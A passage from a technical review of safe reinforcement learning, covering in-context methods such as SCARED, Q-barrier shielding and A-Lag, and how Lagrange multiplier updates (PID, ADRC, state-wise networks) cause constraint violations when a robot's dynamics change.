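Like Zuo and Stradi's learner, the controller can meet the constraint on average while running an infeasible policy. If the grippy-floor candidate runs on the slippery floor with a share of 0.05, the expected number of overruns is 5 per episode, exactly the cart's budget, but on average 19 episodes in 20 have no overruns and the other has 100. Li and colleagues criticise earlier safe meta-learning methods on similar grounds. The grid experiment also permits such violations. Entering an unsafe cell after five steps incurs a constraint cost of 5.9, almost four times the limit, yet a policy that does this once in a quarter of its episodes is feasible.

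The controller could spread the overruns more evenly by choosing between the two policies at every step. For discounted costs, some such policy has the same expected cost as the original mixture, but calculating its action probabilities requires knowing how often each of the two policies visits each state in the new environment.

Switching to the safe policy after the first overrun would help more, because it would reduce the 100 overruns to one if the safe policy can take over at that point. The designer would then have to predict, during training, the reward and cost of the policy with this switch included. Otherwise, the test would compare the results with predictions for a different policy.

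The designer could also limit the probability that an episode contains any violation, say to 0.01. The guarantee would then apply to individual episodes, but the margin could be at most 0.01, and the first share would fall from 0.09 to about 0.005.

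## Adapting from interaction history with fixed weights

A set of ready-made policies helps only if one of them suits the new environment. A designer can instead train a single network whose input includes everything that has happened there so far. After training, its weights never change, but its behaviour does, because its input keeps growing. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define it by the restriction that all adaptation comes through the input. The policy has the form

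$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,H_t),\qquad \theta\ \text{fixed},$$

where $H_t$ is the history of states, actions, rewards and costs, usually including earlier episodes.

The network is typically a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, which can use any part of a long sequence. It does not have to produce a separate estimate of the friction. Suppose a cart has trained on many floors. At its first stop on a slippery floor, it brakes 1 m before the line and overruns. The history now contains a full brake that slowed the cart at only 2.94 m/s², and in training, such histories came from floors that required early braking. The cart can therefore brake 1.6 m before the line at its next stop, with the same weights. The meta-learned cart became safe only after three weight updates and 300 overruns.

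Training takes one of two forms. In reinforcement pretraining, the network runs many episodes in a row in each training environment, and the algorithm maximises its total reward over all of them. Exploring in the first episode is therefore worthwhile if it raises the reward in later ones. In algorithm distillation, an ordinary learning algorithm first trains a separate policy in each environment, and the engineer records every episode, including the early ones where the policy performs poorly. The network then learns to predict each action in these records from the history before it. If this works, the network reproduces the algorithm's improvement across episodes and not just the final policy's behaviour. Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD) uses records from a safe learning algorithm such as PPO-Lag.

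### The remaining budget as an input

The history shows how much cost the robot has incurred, but not how much its user will accept, so Moeini and colleagues give the network the remaining budget as another input. This input starts each episode at the full budget and falls with every cost. For the cart, it would be 5 at the start and 2 after three overruns. Training uses many budgets, so the network can learn to be more cautious when little is left, and the user can change the budget later without retraining.

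Safe AD also takes a target for the remaining reward, so the user has to choose two compatible targets, which is difficult in an unfamiliar environment. For example, 100 fast stops without an overrun may be impossible on a slippery floor.

A network that takes the remaining budget as an input can still exceed it, because the network avoids actions that would use too much of the budget only to the extent that it learned to in training. Tomashevskiy's budget-based shield instead replaces such actions.

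### SCARED

Moeini and colleagues' own method, SCARED, uses reinforcement pretraining. It runs $K$ episodes in a row in each environment and requires every one of them to meet the budget in expectation:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[G_k]\le d\ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $R_k$ and $G_k$ are the reward and cost of episode $k$. The first episode, when the network knows least, has the same limit as the last.

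The standard Lagrangian method would give each episode its own multiplier. The designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for late episodes would get fewer updates whenever a training run was shorter. Moeini and colleagues found this unstable. A single shared multiplier avoids the problem but over-penalises safe episodes. Suppose the budget is 10, the first episode has an expected cost of 14, and a later one has an expected cost of 6. If the first episode needs a multiplier of 3 to stay within budget, the later episode is also penalised 3 for each unit of cost. The policy then gives up any reward worth less than 3 per unit of cost in the later episode, even though that episode is 4 units under budget.

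SCARED keeps the single multiplier but applies it only to the excess:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_k R_k\Big]-\lambda\sum_k\max\big\{0,\;\mathbb E_\pi[G_k]-d\big\}.$$

The later episode now incurs no penalty. The multiplier rises while the worst episode exceeds the budget and falls when all episodes are below it. Moeini and colleagues prove that any point where both the policy and the multiplier stop changing is an optimal feasible solution, and that every optimal solution corresponds to such a point. They assume that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value, and do not prove that training reaches such a point. The theorem concerns the problem the algorithm optimises, so it does not guarantee safety in an environment absent from training.

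The implementation is stricter than the theorem because it penalises any episode whose realised cost exceeds the budget, even if the cart meets its budget on average.

The experiments used five environments. In a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, the agent observes only its own position and must find the goal and obstacles by reaching them. Two simulated robots, Point and Car, do the same in continuous space without range sensors. A simulated cheetah and ant run under speed limits that vary between tasks. In all five environments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as the history grew, and larger budgets led to more reward. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Safe AD improved more slowly on the grid. Its cost did not fall in the navigation tasks, and with the ant its cost rose while its reward fell.

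### Latent Q-barrier shielding

SCARED's network can still choose an action whose expected future cost exceeds the remaining budget. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues add a check at the moment of choice. Four networks, called critics, estimate the cost still to come after each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest estimate, $\hat Q_C$. With $B_t$ as the remaining budget, it multiplies the action's probability by

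$$\exp\!\big(-\max\{0,\;\hat Q_C(s_t,H_t,a)-B_t\}\big)$$

and rescales the results to sum to 1. For robots with continuous actions, it draws eight candidates from the policy and weights them by this factor alone. Everything the shield has learned is fixed before deployment, so it adapts only through the history and the remaining budget.

Suppose 2 units of budget remain and three equally likely actions have predicted future costs of 1, 3 and 5. The shield changes their probabilities to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. This makes actions predicted to exceed the budget less likely, but they are still chosen 29% of the time. A hard version that rejects these actions performed similarly in most environments.

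Kwon and colleagues show that an episode's cost exceeds the budget by at most a sum of errors over its steps. Each step contributes the gap between the chosen action's predicted cost and the lowest predicted cost among the candidates, plus errors in the critics and in a learned model of the dynamics. The bound assumes that the critics initially predict that at least one action will stay within the budget. If the errors add up to 0.05 per step, a 200-step episode can exceed the budget by 10, which is twice the largest budget in the running tasks. The analysis also does not cover the deployed shield's multiplication of the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with predicted costs.

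Averaged over 100 test tasks, the shield changed SCARED's results as follows:

| Environment | Reward per episode | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 → 324 | 1.34 → 0.34 |
| Cheetah | 253 → 154 | 1.84 → 0.35 |

With Point and Car, the shielded policy incurred more cost than SCARED at first, but less from the third episode onwards with Point and from the second with Car. Over the whole deployment, averaged across budgets, it lowered cost by only 1% to 2% in these two tasks. On the grid, cost fell below SCARED's only when the shield was combined with training to predict the dynamics. Adding only the shield gave a cost of 1.75, and adding only the training gave 2.00, both worse than SCARED.

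### Learning from a budget-aware teacher

Safe AD can only imitate what its records contain, and the records of a safe learning algorithm with one fixed limit do not show how to explore an unfamiliar environment without using much of the safety budget, or how to behave when that budget is small. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon et al.) replaces the learning algorithm with a hand-designed teacher that receives the same information as the network.

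The teacher first searches, taking more risks when more budget remains. On the grid, it tries an untested move with a probability between 0.1 and 1 that rises with the remaining budget, and it never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it finds the goal, it takes the shortest known path without costs. With the cheetah and ant, it raises the speed every 25 steps, if the budget allows, until it incurs its first cost. It then narrows down the hidden limit by testing speeds between the fastest safe one and the slowest unsafe one. The network therefore learns to probe from a teacher that deliberately uses part of the budget to gain information.

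The teacher exceeded the budget in 5% to 33% of the recorded episodes, depending on the environment and the quality of its controller. A network that imitates the teacher will reproduce some of those violations.

Kwon and colleagues drew a new budget at random for each record and compared this with always using the largest budget. On the grid, varied budgets raised Safe AD's final reward from about 0.73 to 0.89 and lowered its cost by about 0.8 per episode. For Point, varied budgets nearly doubled the success rate but also increased the cost. The test budgets varied too, which gave varied budgets an advantage in the comparison.

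### A multiplier that changes between episodes

The same paper introduces A-Lag, which adds a correction to Safe AD during deployment. A small extra output, the cost head, predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action. Training the cost head leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In episode $k$, the policy becomes

$$\pi_{\lambda_k}(a\mid s,H)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s,H)\,e^{-\lambda_k\hat c(s,H,a)}.$$

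The multiplier starts at zero and changes only between episodes:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\lambda_{\max}\,\frac{G_k-d}{d_{\max}},\qquad\text{limited to the range }[0,\lambda_{\max}],$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest budget used in that environment. Kwon and colleagues choose $\lambda_{\max}$ on the training tasks. For the ant, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 30 and $d_{\max}$ is 15. If the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 11, the multiplier rises from 0 to 12. Two episodes that cost 1 each then bring it back to 4 and 0. It offers no protection in the first episode and cannot react to overspending until the episode is over, a form of the delay that the next section covers in general.

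With the history held fixed, raising the multiplier never increases the expected predicted cost of the next action, but it can still increase the cost of the episode, because different actions lead to different states. The cost head also predicts only the next step's cost. When the cart is 1.2 m from the line on a slippery floor, coasting has no immediate cost, so no multiplier would make the cart brake. By the time another step of coasting would take it over the line, it can no longer stop before the line. A-Lag suits speed limits better, because the cost arises as soon as the robot exceeds the limit.

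### Fewer violations with the same excess cost

The tests used the same five types of environment, with three training seeds and 15 deployments per test task, each with its own budget. Each environment had 30 test tasks, except the grid, which had 32. A deployment lasted 50 episodes on the grid, 20 for Point and Car, and 10 for the cheetah and ant. The network kept its history throughout each deployment and started the next one with none.

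A-Lag's mean cost was lower than Safe AD's in all five environments. On the grid and with Car, it also violated the budget less often and had less excess cost, but its final reward was 6% to 7% lower. With Point, the violation rate hardly changed, from 0.139 to 0.137. The results for the ant and cheetah are more complicated. The middle column shows A-Lag with its multiplier held at zero. "Average overshoot" is the mean excess among violating episodes only.

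| | Safe AD | A-Lag, multiplier at 0 | A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: violation rate | 0.356 | 0.210 | 0.184 |
| Ant: average overshoot | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Ant: mean excess cost | 2.17 | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Ant: final reward | 350.9 | 289.0 | 286.4 |
| Cheetah: violation rate | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.158 |
| Cheetah: average overshoot | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Cheetah: mean excess cost | 2.46 | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Cheetah: final reward | 206.7 | 220.9 | 218.5 |

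In 1,000 ant episodes, Safe AD exceeds the budget about 356 times, by 6 on average, and A-Lag exceeds it about 184 times, by 12 on average. A-Lag has about half as many violations, but they are twice as large, so the mean excess per episode is almost the same. With the cheetah, A-Lag has more violations than Safe AD, but they are smaller, and its mean excess is lower.

The middle column shows that most of the ant's improvement is present with the multiplier off, when the violation rate is already down to 0.210 and the reward has already dropped to 289.0. A-Lag at zero trains its policy on the same objective as Safe AD, so this difference may be chance variation between training runs. Turning the multiplier on removes only a few more violations and raises the mean excess from 1.56 to 2.23. Removing violations cannot increase the total excess, so some episodes must have gone further over the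 budget than before. Penalising immediate cost may have pushed the ant into movements that caused larger costs later, but the experiment does not test this. Most of the accompanying rise in mean cost came from one of the three seeds.

The multiplier lowered both measures with the cheetah. The violation rate is still higher than Safe AD's because the network's rate was already higher before the multiplier acted.

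A-Lag's advantage also depends on the training data. Kwon and colleagues retrained A-Lag and Safe AD on half as many records, with five mixtures of strong and weak teachers. A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 combinations of environment and mixture. With only weak teachers, its cost for the ant was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD. Kwon and colleagues did not test A-Lag against SCARED or the Q-barrier shield, which learn by interacting with the training environments instead of from fixed records.

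### Hidden layouts and new physics

All these safety tests vary hidden goals, obstacles or speed limits but keep the robots' physics the same, so what the network learned about how the robot moves remains correct. After a single collision, the robot can avoid that spot by steering as it learned to in training. A drop in friction would change the outcome of every manoeuvre, including steering around a known obstacle. It could also make the cost head and critics wrong, because they learned the consequences of actions under the old physics. The tests therefore show that a network with fixed weights can use past costs to behave more safely, but they are only indirect evidence about adapting to new dynamics.

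Better evidence about adapting to changed physics comes from work without a cost budget. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one transformer to control walking in many randomly generated simulated robots with widely varying masses, joints and motor properties. On ten robot models absent from training, it scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, where 1 means reaching the goal. Policies trained separately for each robot scored 0.99, and a recurrent network with the same training as the transformer scored 0.37. On real robots, the transformer adapted to added weight, a locked knee and wheels that suddenly locked.

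When LocoFormer could not adapt within one attempt, it used its memory of falling to do better in the next. This shows that a history can carry information about new physics, but a fall is often the event that a cost budget is meant to prevent. None of these in-context studies combines changed physics with a cost budget. The closest experiments are on Adaptive Shielding, which infers the physics explicitly.

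### Old evidence and long deployments

Interaction history can also mislead a network when the environment changes. Run and Ding point out that old experience may then no longer describe the current environment, and that tests on new tasks do not show whether a network can recover from a change during deployment. In the SCARED, Q-barrier and A-Lag tests, the task stays fixed for the whole deployment. The Q-barrier network for Point and Car takes the last 1,500 steps as input, or about 20 full episodes, so readings from the old floor could stay in its input for that long after the floor changes. Using environments that change midway through training might train a network to discount old readings.

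Performance can deteriorate even when nothing changes. Kwon and colleagues ran the Q-barrier policy for 100 episodes, although its training sequences had covered about 20:

| | Episode 20 | Episode 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Point: reward | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Point: cost | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| Car: reward | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Car: cost | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The input never exceeded its training length because old steps dropped out as new ones arrived. The network may have failed because it had rarely encountered histories from so late in a deployment. Clearing the history at intervals might help, but the robot would then have to relearn the environment and would violate constraints while doing so.

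### Comparison with updating the weights

Fixed-weight adaptation is faster once the robot is in use because it can respond to one informative transition, whereas a gradient update needs a batch of experience. Most of the learning happens beforehand in simulation, where SCARED used about a million steps for the small grid alone.

Neither approach removes the risk in the first episode, when there is no history and no data for an update. A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost fell after the first episode in all five environments, so much of the harm came before it had adapted. SCARED's training objective limits the first episode's cost, but only for environments like those in training. Xu and Zhu's method and Ni and Kamgarpour's offer stronger protection because both begin with a policy that is safe in every expected environment. A designer could train a history-reading network to begin just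 as cautiously, but it would earn less reward early on.

Updating the weights can in principle adapt a policy to more changes than keeping them fixed, because with enough data the policy can learn behaviour that was absent from training. A fixed network can only use its history in ways it learned during training. SCARED's tests go beyond familiar layouts by placing obstacles and goals mostly near the edges, after training with them mostly near the centre. However, the layouts overlap, since a corner of the 9 × 9 grid was still about 6% as likely as the centre to contain an obstacle in training. In the A-Lag tests, where the shift was similar, no method reached Point's goal in more than 35% of final episodes.

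*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee) aims to make behaviour safer with fixed weights by selecting feasible stretches of behaviour and feeding them back to the network as part of its input. The method reduced cost and failures on standard simulated benchmarks while maintaining or improving reward.

Fixed-weight methods so far have weaker guarantees than Ni and Kamgarpour's, which covers the cost of every policy they run. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that suitable weights let a transformer perform an update of SARSA, a standard algorithm for learning the value of actions, entirely within its input. A fixed network can therefore run a learning algorithm, but SARSA has no cost budget.

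Fixed weights make testing easier because engineers can test the exact network they will deploy, whereas continued training produces policies that nobody has tested. The tests must include histories as long as those in deployment, since the Q-barrier policy for Car looked excellent at episode 20 but had almost stopped reaching its goal by episode 50.

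## Violations caused by a slowly adjusting Lagrange multiplier

When training continues during deployment, a Lagrangian method has to adjust both the policy and the multiplier that weights cost in the objective. If a change in dynamics makes cost harder to avoid, the old multiplier is too low. It rises only when the measured cost exceeds the budget, so the method corrects itself only through violations, and the multiplier's step size largely determines how many occur.

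### The update and its delays

After running policy $\pi_k$ and measuring its cost, the algorithm sets

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k,p)-d\big)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy trained at multiplier $\lambda$ has an expected cost of $a-\lambda$ per episode. On the old floor $a$ is 45, so the multiplier settles at 20 and the cost at 25. Then someone spills water and $a$ jumps to 80. At the old multiplier the cost is now 60, which is 35 over the budget, and the multiplier has to reach 55 to bring it back to 25.

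Three delays stand in the way:

- **Estimating the new cost.** The algorithm averages over a batch of episodes because single episodes are noisy. If a batch has ten episodes, all ten run at the old multiplier before anything changes.
- **Moving the multiplier.** With a step size of 0.1, the first excess of 35 raises the multiplier only from 20 to 23.5. Even if the policy responds at once, it takes 34 updates to bring the excess below 1.
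- **Moving the policy.** The policy responds to a new price through gradient steps, which PPO deliberately keeps small. A-Lag avoids this delay by applying its multiplier directly to the action probabilities.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore run many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect.

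### The total excess

As long as the multiplier stays above zero, each update changes it by exactly $\eta$ times the excess. Adding up $K$ updates cancels all the multipliers in between and leaves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k,p)-d\big)=\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta}.$$

In the example, the total is (55 − 20)/0.1 = 350. This matches the direct sum, since the excess starts at 35 and shrinks by 10% per update. With ten episodes per update, the total over episodes is 3,500. If the multiplier reaches zero along the way, the sum is at most the right-hand side.

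The identity holds however the policy responds, but it determines only the signed sum. Suppose each update moves the policy only a tenth of the way towards the behaviour that suits the current multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling, so it peaks when the cost returns to the budget of 25. The peak is about 67 instead of 55, and the cost drops to about 18 before it recovers. The signed sum is still 350, but it now consists of about 500 above the budget and 150 below.

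The identity also holds only for measured costs. If the algorithm underestimates every cost by 1, the true total grows by an extra 1 with each update while the error lasts.

### Proportional and derivative terms

The ordinary update adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues introduced a multiplier with the other two terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

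$$\lambda_k=\max\big\{0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\max(0,\,J_k-J_{k-1})\big\}.$$

Here $J_k$ is the measured cost, $\Delta_k=J_k-d$ is its excess over the budget $d$, and $I_k$ is the running sum of excesses, kept at zero or above. The integral gain $K_I$ acts as the step size. The proportional term responds to the current excess, and the derivative term responds to a rise in cost, even before the cost reaches the budget.

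Suppose the proportional gain is 1 and the multiplier and policy both respond within the same step. The multiplier immediately rises to 37.5, which lowers the cost to 80 − 37.5 = 42.5 and the first excess from 35 to 17.5. The total excess is still 350, because the proportional and derivative terms are zero once the cost is back at the budget, so the integral term alone must supply the rise from 20 to 55. The excess now shrinks by only 5% per update and takes 56 updates to fall below 1. Whether a smaller but longer violation is better depends on the kind of damage that violations do.

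Assuming a same-step response is optimistic. If the multiplier reacts one update late and the policy then responds fully, the first batch still has an excess of 35. With a gain of 1, the cost then alternates between about 60 and 20, and the swings grow.

The proportional term is more useful when the policy is slow. In the example with the slow policy, a gain of 1 removes the overshoot, so the excess above the budget falls from about 500 to 350. It also leaves room for a larger integral gain, which lowers the total itself:

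| Proportional gain | Largest integral gain without oscillation | Signed total excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 350 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 88 |

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs per setting. They measured violations by summing the amounts by which cost exceeded its limit during training. Adding a proportional term lowered this sum on all four tasks for integral gains below 0.1. A large integral gain alone also removed the oscillations in cost, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. In one task with a 12-jointed robot, the derivative term eliminated the remaining overshoot.

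They also showed how much the gains depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the multiplier must be ten times larger too, so raising it from zero to that value at the same step size takes ten times the excess. Rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient made training nearly identical when rewards varied by a factor of 100. This could help after a change in dynamics that alters how much reward is available, but the experiments only rescaled the reward and didn't change the robots' physics.

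### Active disturbance rejection

Active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC, is a method from control engineering that estimates everything pushing a system off course and compensates for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use it to set the multiplier. An observer estimates the combined effect on cost of policy changes, noise and anything else except the multiplier. The controller also follows a temporary target that starts at the current cost $J_0$ and falls smoothly to the budget. If the cost is steady at first, the target is

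$$r(t)=d+(J_0-d)(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t},$$

where $c_r$ sets how fast the target tightens. Substituting the observer's estimate into the control rule gives a PID controller with linked gains that tracks $r$ instead of $d$, plus a correction for the curvature of the target.

The temporary target prevents abrupt changes in the multiplier by permitting violations. If the cost followed the target exactly, it would exceed the budget $d$ by a total of $2(J_0-d)/c_r$. If the controller restarted the target after the spill, with $J_0=60$ and $c_r=0.1$ per update, the total would be 700, twice that of the ordinary update. With $c_r=0.25$, it would be 280. The method sets the target at the start of training, so if the floor changed much later, the target would already be close to the budget of 25.

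The experiments combined three simulated robots with four tasks, using a budget of 25 and five seeds. These are the violation rates and mean excess costs during training with PPO:

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 90%, 59.8 | 85%, 45.3 | 50%, 14.8 |
| Car, driving in a circle | 47%, 15.9 | 53%, 12.3 | 21%, 7.7 |
| Racing car, reaching a goal | 81%, 31.2 | 72%, 27.1 | 47%, 12.3 |
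| Racing car, pushing a box | 58%, 15.5 | 71%, 28.2 | 47%, 12.5 |

The paper describes the excess as an average over violating episodes, but the value matches the reported mean costs only if it is an average over all episodes.

ADRC did best on all four tasks, although the comparison put PID at a disadvantage. PID's integral gain was 0.01, while the ordinary multiplier's step size was 0.035. Under the update rules in the paper, PID therefore needed 3.5 times as much accumulated excess to raise the multiplier by the same amount. ADRC still needs tuning. On the racing car's goal task, changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. Without the temporary target the rate was 65%, and without the observer it was 54%, compared with 33% for the full method in the same set of runs.

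Each robot's physics stayed fixed during training, so the results concern ordinary learning from scratch. The theory does not cover a spill either, because its bound on the tracking error is proportional to how fast the disturbance can change, and there is no useful limit on how fast friction can drop. The bound also applies to a simplified model of how cost responds to the multiplier, not to the training process itself.

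### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network that gives each state its own multiplier, because their constraint has to hold from every starting state. Such networks tend to oscillate more than a single multiplier. Raising the multiplier near an obstacle can also raise it in safe states nearby, and when the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, the network can lose the high multipliers it learned there.

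Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Let $F(x)$ be the expected future cost from state $x$, which should not exceed zero, and let $\rho$ be the strength of the penalty. Where the constraint is active, the effective price on cost is $\lambda(x)+\rho F(x)$, so the penalty acts like a proportional term. After the policy update, this effective price becomes the target for the new multiplier:

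$$\lambda_{k+1}(x)=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k(x)+\rho F(x)\big\}.$$

The network learns this target by regression. Earlier methods adjusted the network's weights directly by gradient ascent, which can change the multipliers by amounts quite different from those intended.

The violation at each update now equals the change in the multiplier divided by $\rho$, so the identity applies again with $\rho$ as the step size. In the single-multiplier example, $\rho=5$ would cut the first excess to 5.8 and the total to 7. However, this calculation assumes that the policy fully adapts before each multiplier update, so it leaves out every violation while the policy adapts from its starting cost of 60. In the implementation, the multiplier network updates only once every 200 policy updates. For a robot that learns during deployment, the total would have to include the violations between multiplier updates.

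Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and four million steps each. ALaM had the best combination of reward and cost at the end of training. The single multiplier and an earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly, while PID reduced the oscillations but often earned less reward. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent restored some of the oscillation. The paper also cites an empirical study in which PID frequently failed to beat the ordinary update. In the goal task, the learned multipliers rose in a wider area around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, which reflects its longer braking distance.

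These tests again cover ordinary training without a change in physics. The convergence proof assumes fixed dynamics and a cost that is convex in the policy. The next section covers damaged-robot tests of PPO-Lag and PID, which give more direct evidence about changed physics.

### How the bounds grow with the amount of change

Some theory does allow the dynamics to change. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, measure the total change $B$ by adding up, from each episode to the next, the changes in transition probabilities, rewards, costs and the optimal policy. For a finite number of states and actions, and if some policy always satisfies the constraint by a margin of at least $m$, the violation over $K$ episodes is at most of order

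$$\frac{K^{2/3}B^{1/3}}{m},$$

ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem and the length of an episode. If the floor alternates between wet and dry, $B$ is proportional to the number of switches, so eight times as many switches double the bound. The bound per episode is proportional to $(B/K)^{1/3}$. It shrinks over time only if changes become rarer. A floor that changes every 1,000 episodes forever keeps it constant.

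This bound covers the signed sum, with a negative total counted as zero. Ding and Lavaei defend that choice with examples such as energy supply, where only the long-run balance matters. Their algorithm also resets the policy to uniformly random actions at regular intervals. This helps it explore a changed environment, but on a moving robot each reset could be dangerous. The designer must know $B$, or an upper bound on it, to set the intervals. Ding and Lavaei leave detecting the changes to future work.

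In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) bring the signed violation down to zero by tightening the constraint by a safety margin. They divide training into blocks and restart the value estimates in each one, but carry the multiplier over. Their proof sums the multiplier updates in the same way as the identity above. The violation is at most a term for the final multiplier, plus estimation errors, minus $K$ times the safety margin. The last term grows fastest, so it eventually outweighs the others.

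For a grid with 49 cells, four actions, ten-step episodes, $B=1$ and a feasible margin of 1, "eventually" in the theorem means after more than $10^{58}$ episodes. In a small grid-world simulation, however, the algorithm quickly learned to satisfy a changing constraint, while two rivals failed, one that ignored the constraint and one that assumed a fixed environment.

The algorithm gives up reward in return. Its regret grows as $K^{4/5}B^{1/3}$ if the designer knows $B$. If not, a second learning algorithm tries different guesses for $B$ and favours those that met the constraint and earned reward. The regret then grows as $K^{8/9}B^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, after a million episodes the average regret per episode falls to 6% of its initial value if $B$ is known and 22% if it is not.

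*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) bounds both the regret and the positive-part violation over $T$ episodes by about $\sqrt T+C$, where $C$ measures how much the environment changes. Positive-part violation does not let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. Once $C$ dominates, the bound grows roughly in proportion to it. The result covers only changes in rewards and constraints, so it does not settle what happens when friction changes.

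### Shortening the transition

The identity suggests raising the multiplier directly, without waiting for excess cost to accumulate. Suppose a detector flags the spill after two updates and sets the multiplier to 55. If the policy responds at once, the total excess is 35 + 31.5 = 66.5 instead of 350. Setting the multiplier to 45 would leave another 100 to accumulate, so the detector has to estimate the size of the change as well as flag it. A policy that responds slowly would still cause violations after the multiplier jumps.

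Tightening the budget reduces violations without a detector. If the algorithm aims for 20 instead of 25, the excess above the real budget falls from 350 to 208. However, the policy then earns less reward even when nothing changes. In the example, one more unit of cost on the old floor would bring between 20 and 25 units of reward, so leaving five units unused loses about 112 units of reward per episode. The margin is worth this loss only if changes are frequent or violations are very harmful.

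The designer could also make the multiplier depend on the inferred context. Training would store a multiplier of 20 for the grippy floor and 55 for the slippery one, and the algorithm would switch between them as soon as it recognised the floor. A policy that takes the context as an input could switch at the same time, which would also remove the slow gradient steps. The remaining delay would be the time needed to infer the context, and a wrong estimate would select the wrong multiplier. ALaM's network comes closest to this idea, but its input is the robot's physical state. It can learn that driving fast near an obstacle is dangerous, but it has no input for friction.

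### A multiplier left too high

When the floor dries, $a$ falls from 80 to 45 and the multiplier of 55 is too high. The policy then avoids all cost, which is safe but wasteful. By the same identity, it must leave 350 units of the cost budget unused before the multiplier returns to 20. Each unit would have earned at least 20 units of reward, so the policy loses at least 7,000 units of reward. A false alarm that raises the multiplier from 20 to 55 on an unchanged floor causes the same loss.

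The multiplier can rise much faster than it falls. Cost cannot be negative, so each update lowers the multiplier by at most $\eta d$, or 2.5 in the example, while a large enough violation can raise it by any amount. If the budget $d$ is zero, the multiplier can never fall. Zhang, Yang and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1 in their experiments to keep policies from becoming too cautious.

A low violation rate can hide this error. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues combined ADRC with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, on a simulated hopping robot with a cost limit of 25. The violation rate was 0.9%, compared with 39% for PID, but the reward was 25% lower and the average cost was only 12, so some of the caution may have been unnecessary.

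The problem is worse after a period when no policy can meet the budget. If the cost stays at 30 whatever the policy does, the multiplier rises by 0.5 per update, from 55 to 555 after 1,000 updates. When the floor dries, more than 200 updates pass before the policy incurs any cost. Capping the multiplier at 100 would reduce this to 22 updates. The cap must still be high enough to enforce the budget in the hardest conditions where it can be met, or the policy will keep violating the constraint there.

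A long easy period causes the opposite problem. If $a$ is 20, the cost stays within the budget without any penalty, and the multiplier falls to zero. A jump to 80 then produces an initial excess of 55 and a total excess of 550, compared with a total of 350 when the multiplier started at 20. A designer who expects such jumps can set a minimum for the multiplier. A minimum of 20 would bring the total back to 350, but the policy would give up reward throughout the easy period.

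## Loss of learned constraint satisfaction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a policy that has already learned a task. A slowly adjusting multiplier can cause violations after the dynamics change, but fine-tuning can also undo a policy's safety by giving cost no weight in the new training, or by overwriting safe behaviour while teaching the policy something else.

### Why a step on reward alone raises cost

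Suppose training has found the best policy within the budget and the constraint is active, meaning that the expected cost equals the budget and a looser budget would allow more reward. At that point, with a multiplier $\lambda>0$,

$$\nabla J_r=\lambda\,\nabla J_c.$$

If the reward and cost gradients pointed in different directions, some small change to the weights would raise reward without raising cost, so the policy would not be optimal. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its update on this fact. It removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the cost gradient and follows the rest, which raises reward while leaving cost unchanged for small steps. The remaining gradient is zero at the optimum.

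Now an engineer continues training on reward alone, with step size $\alpha$. The weights move by $\alpha\nabla J_r$, and the cost changes by about

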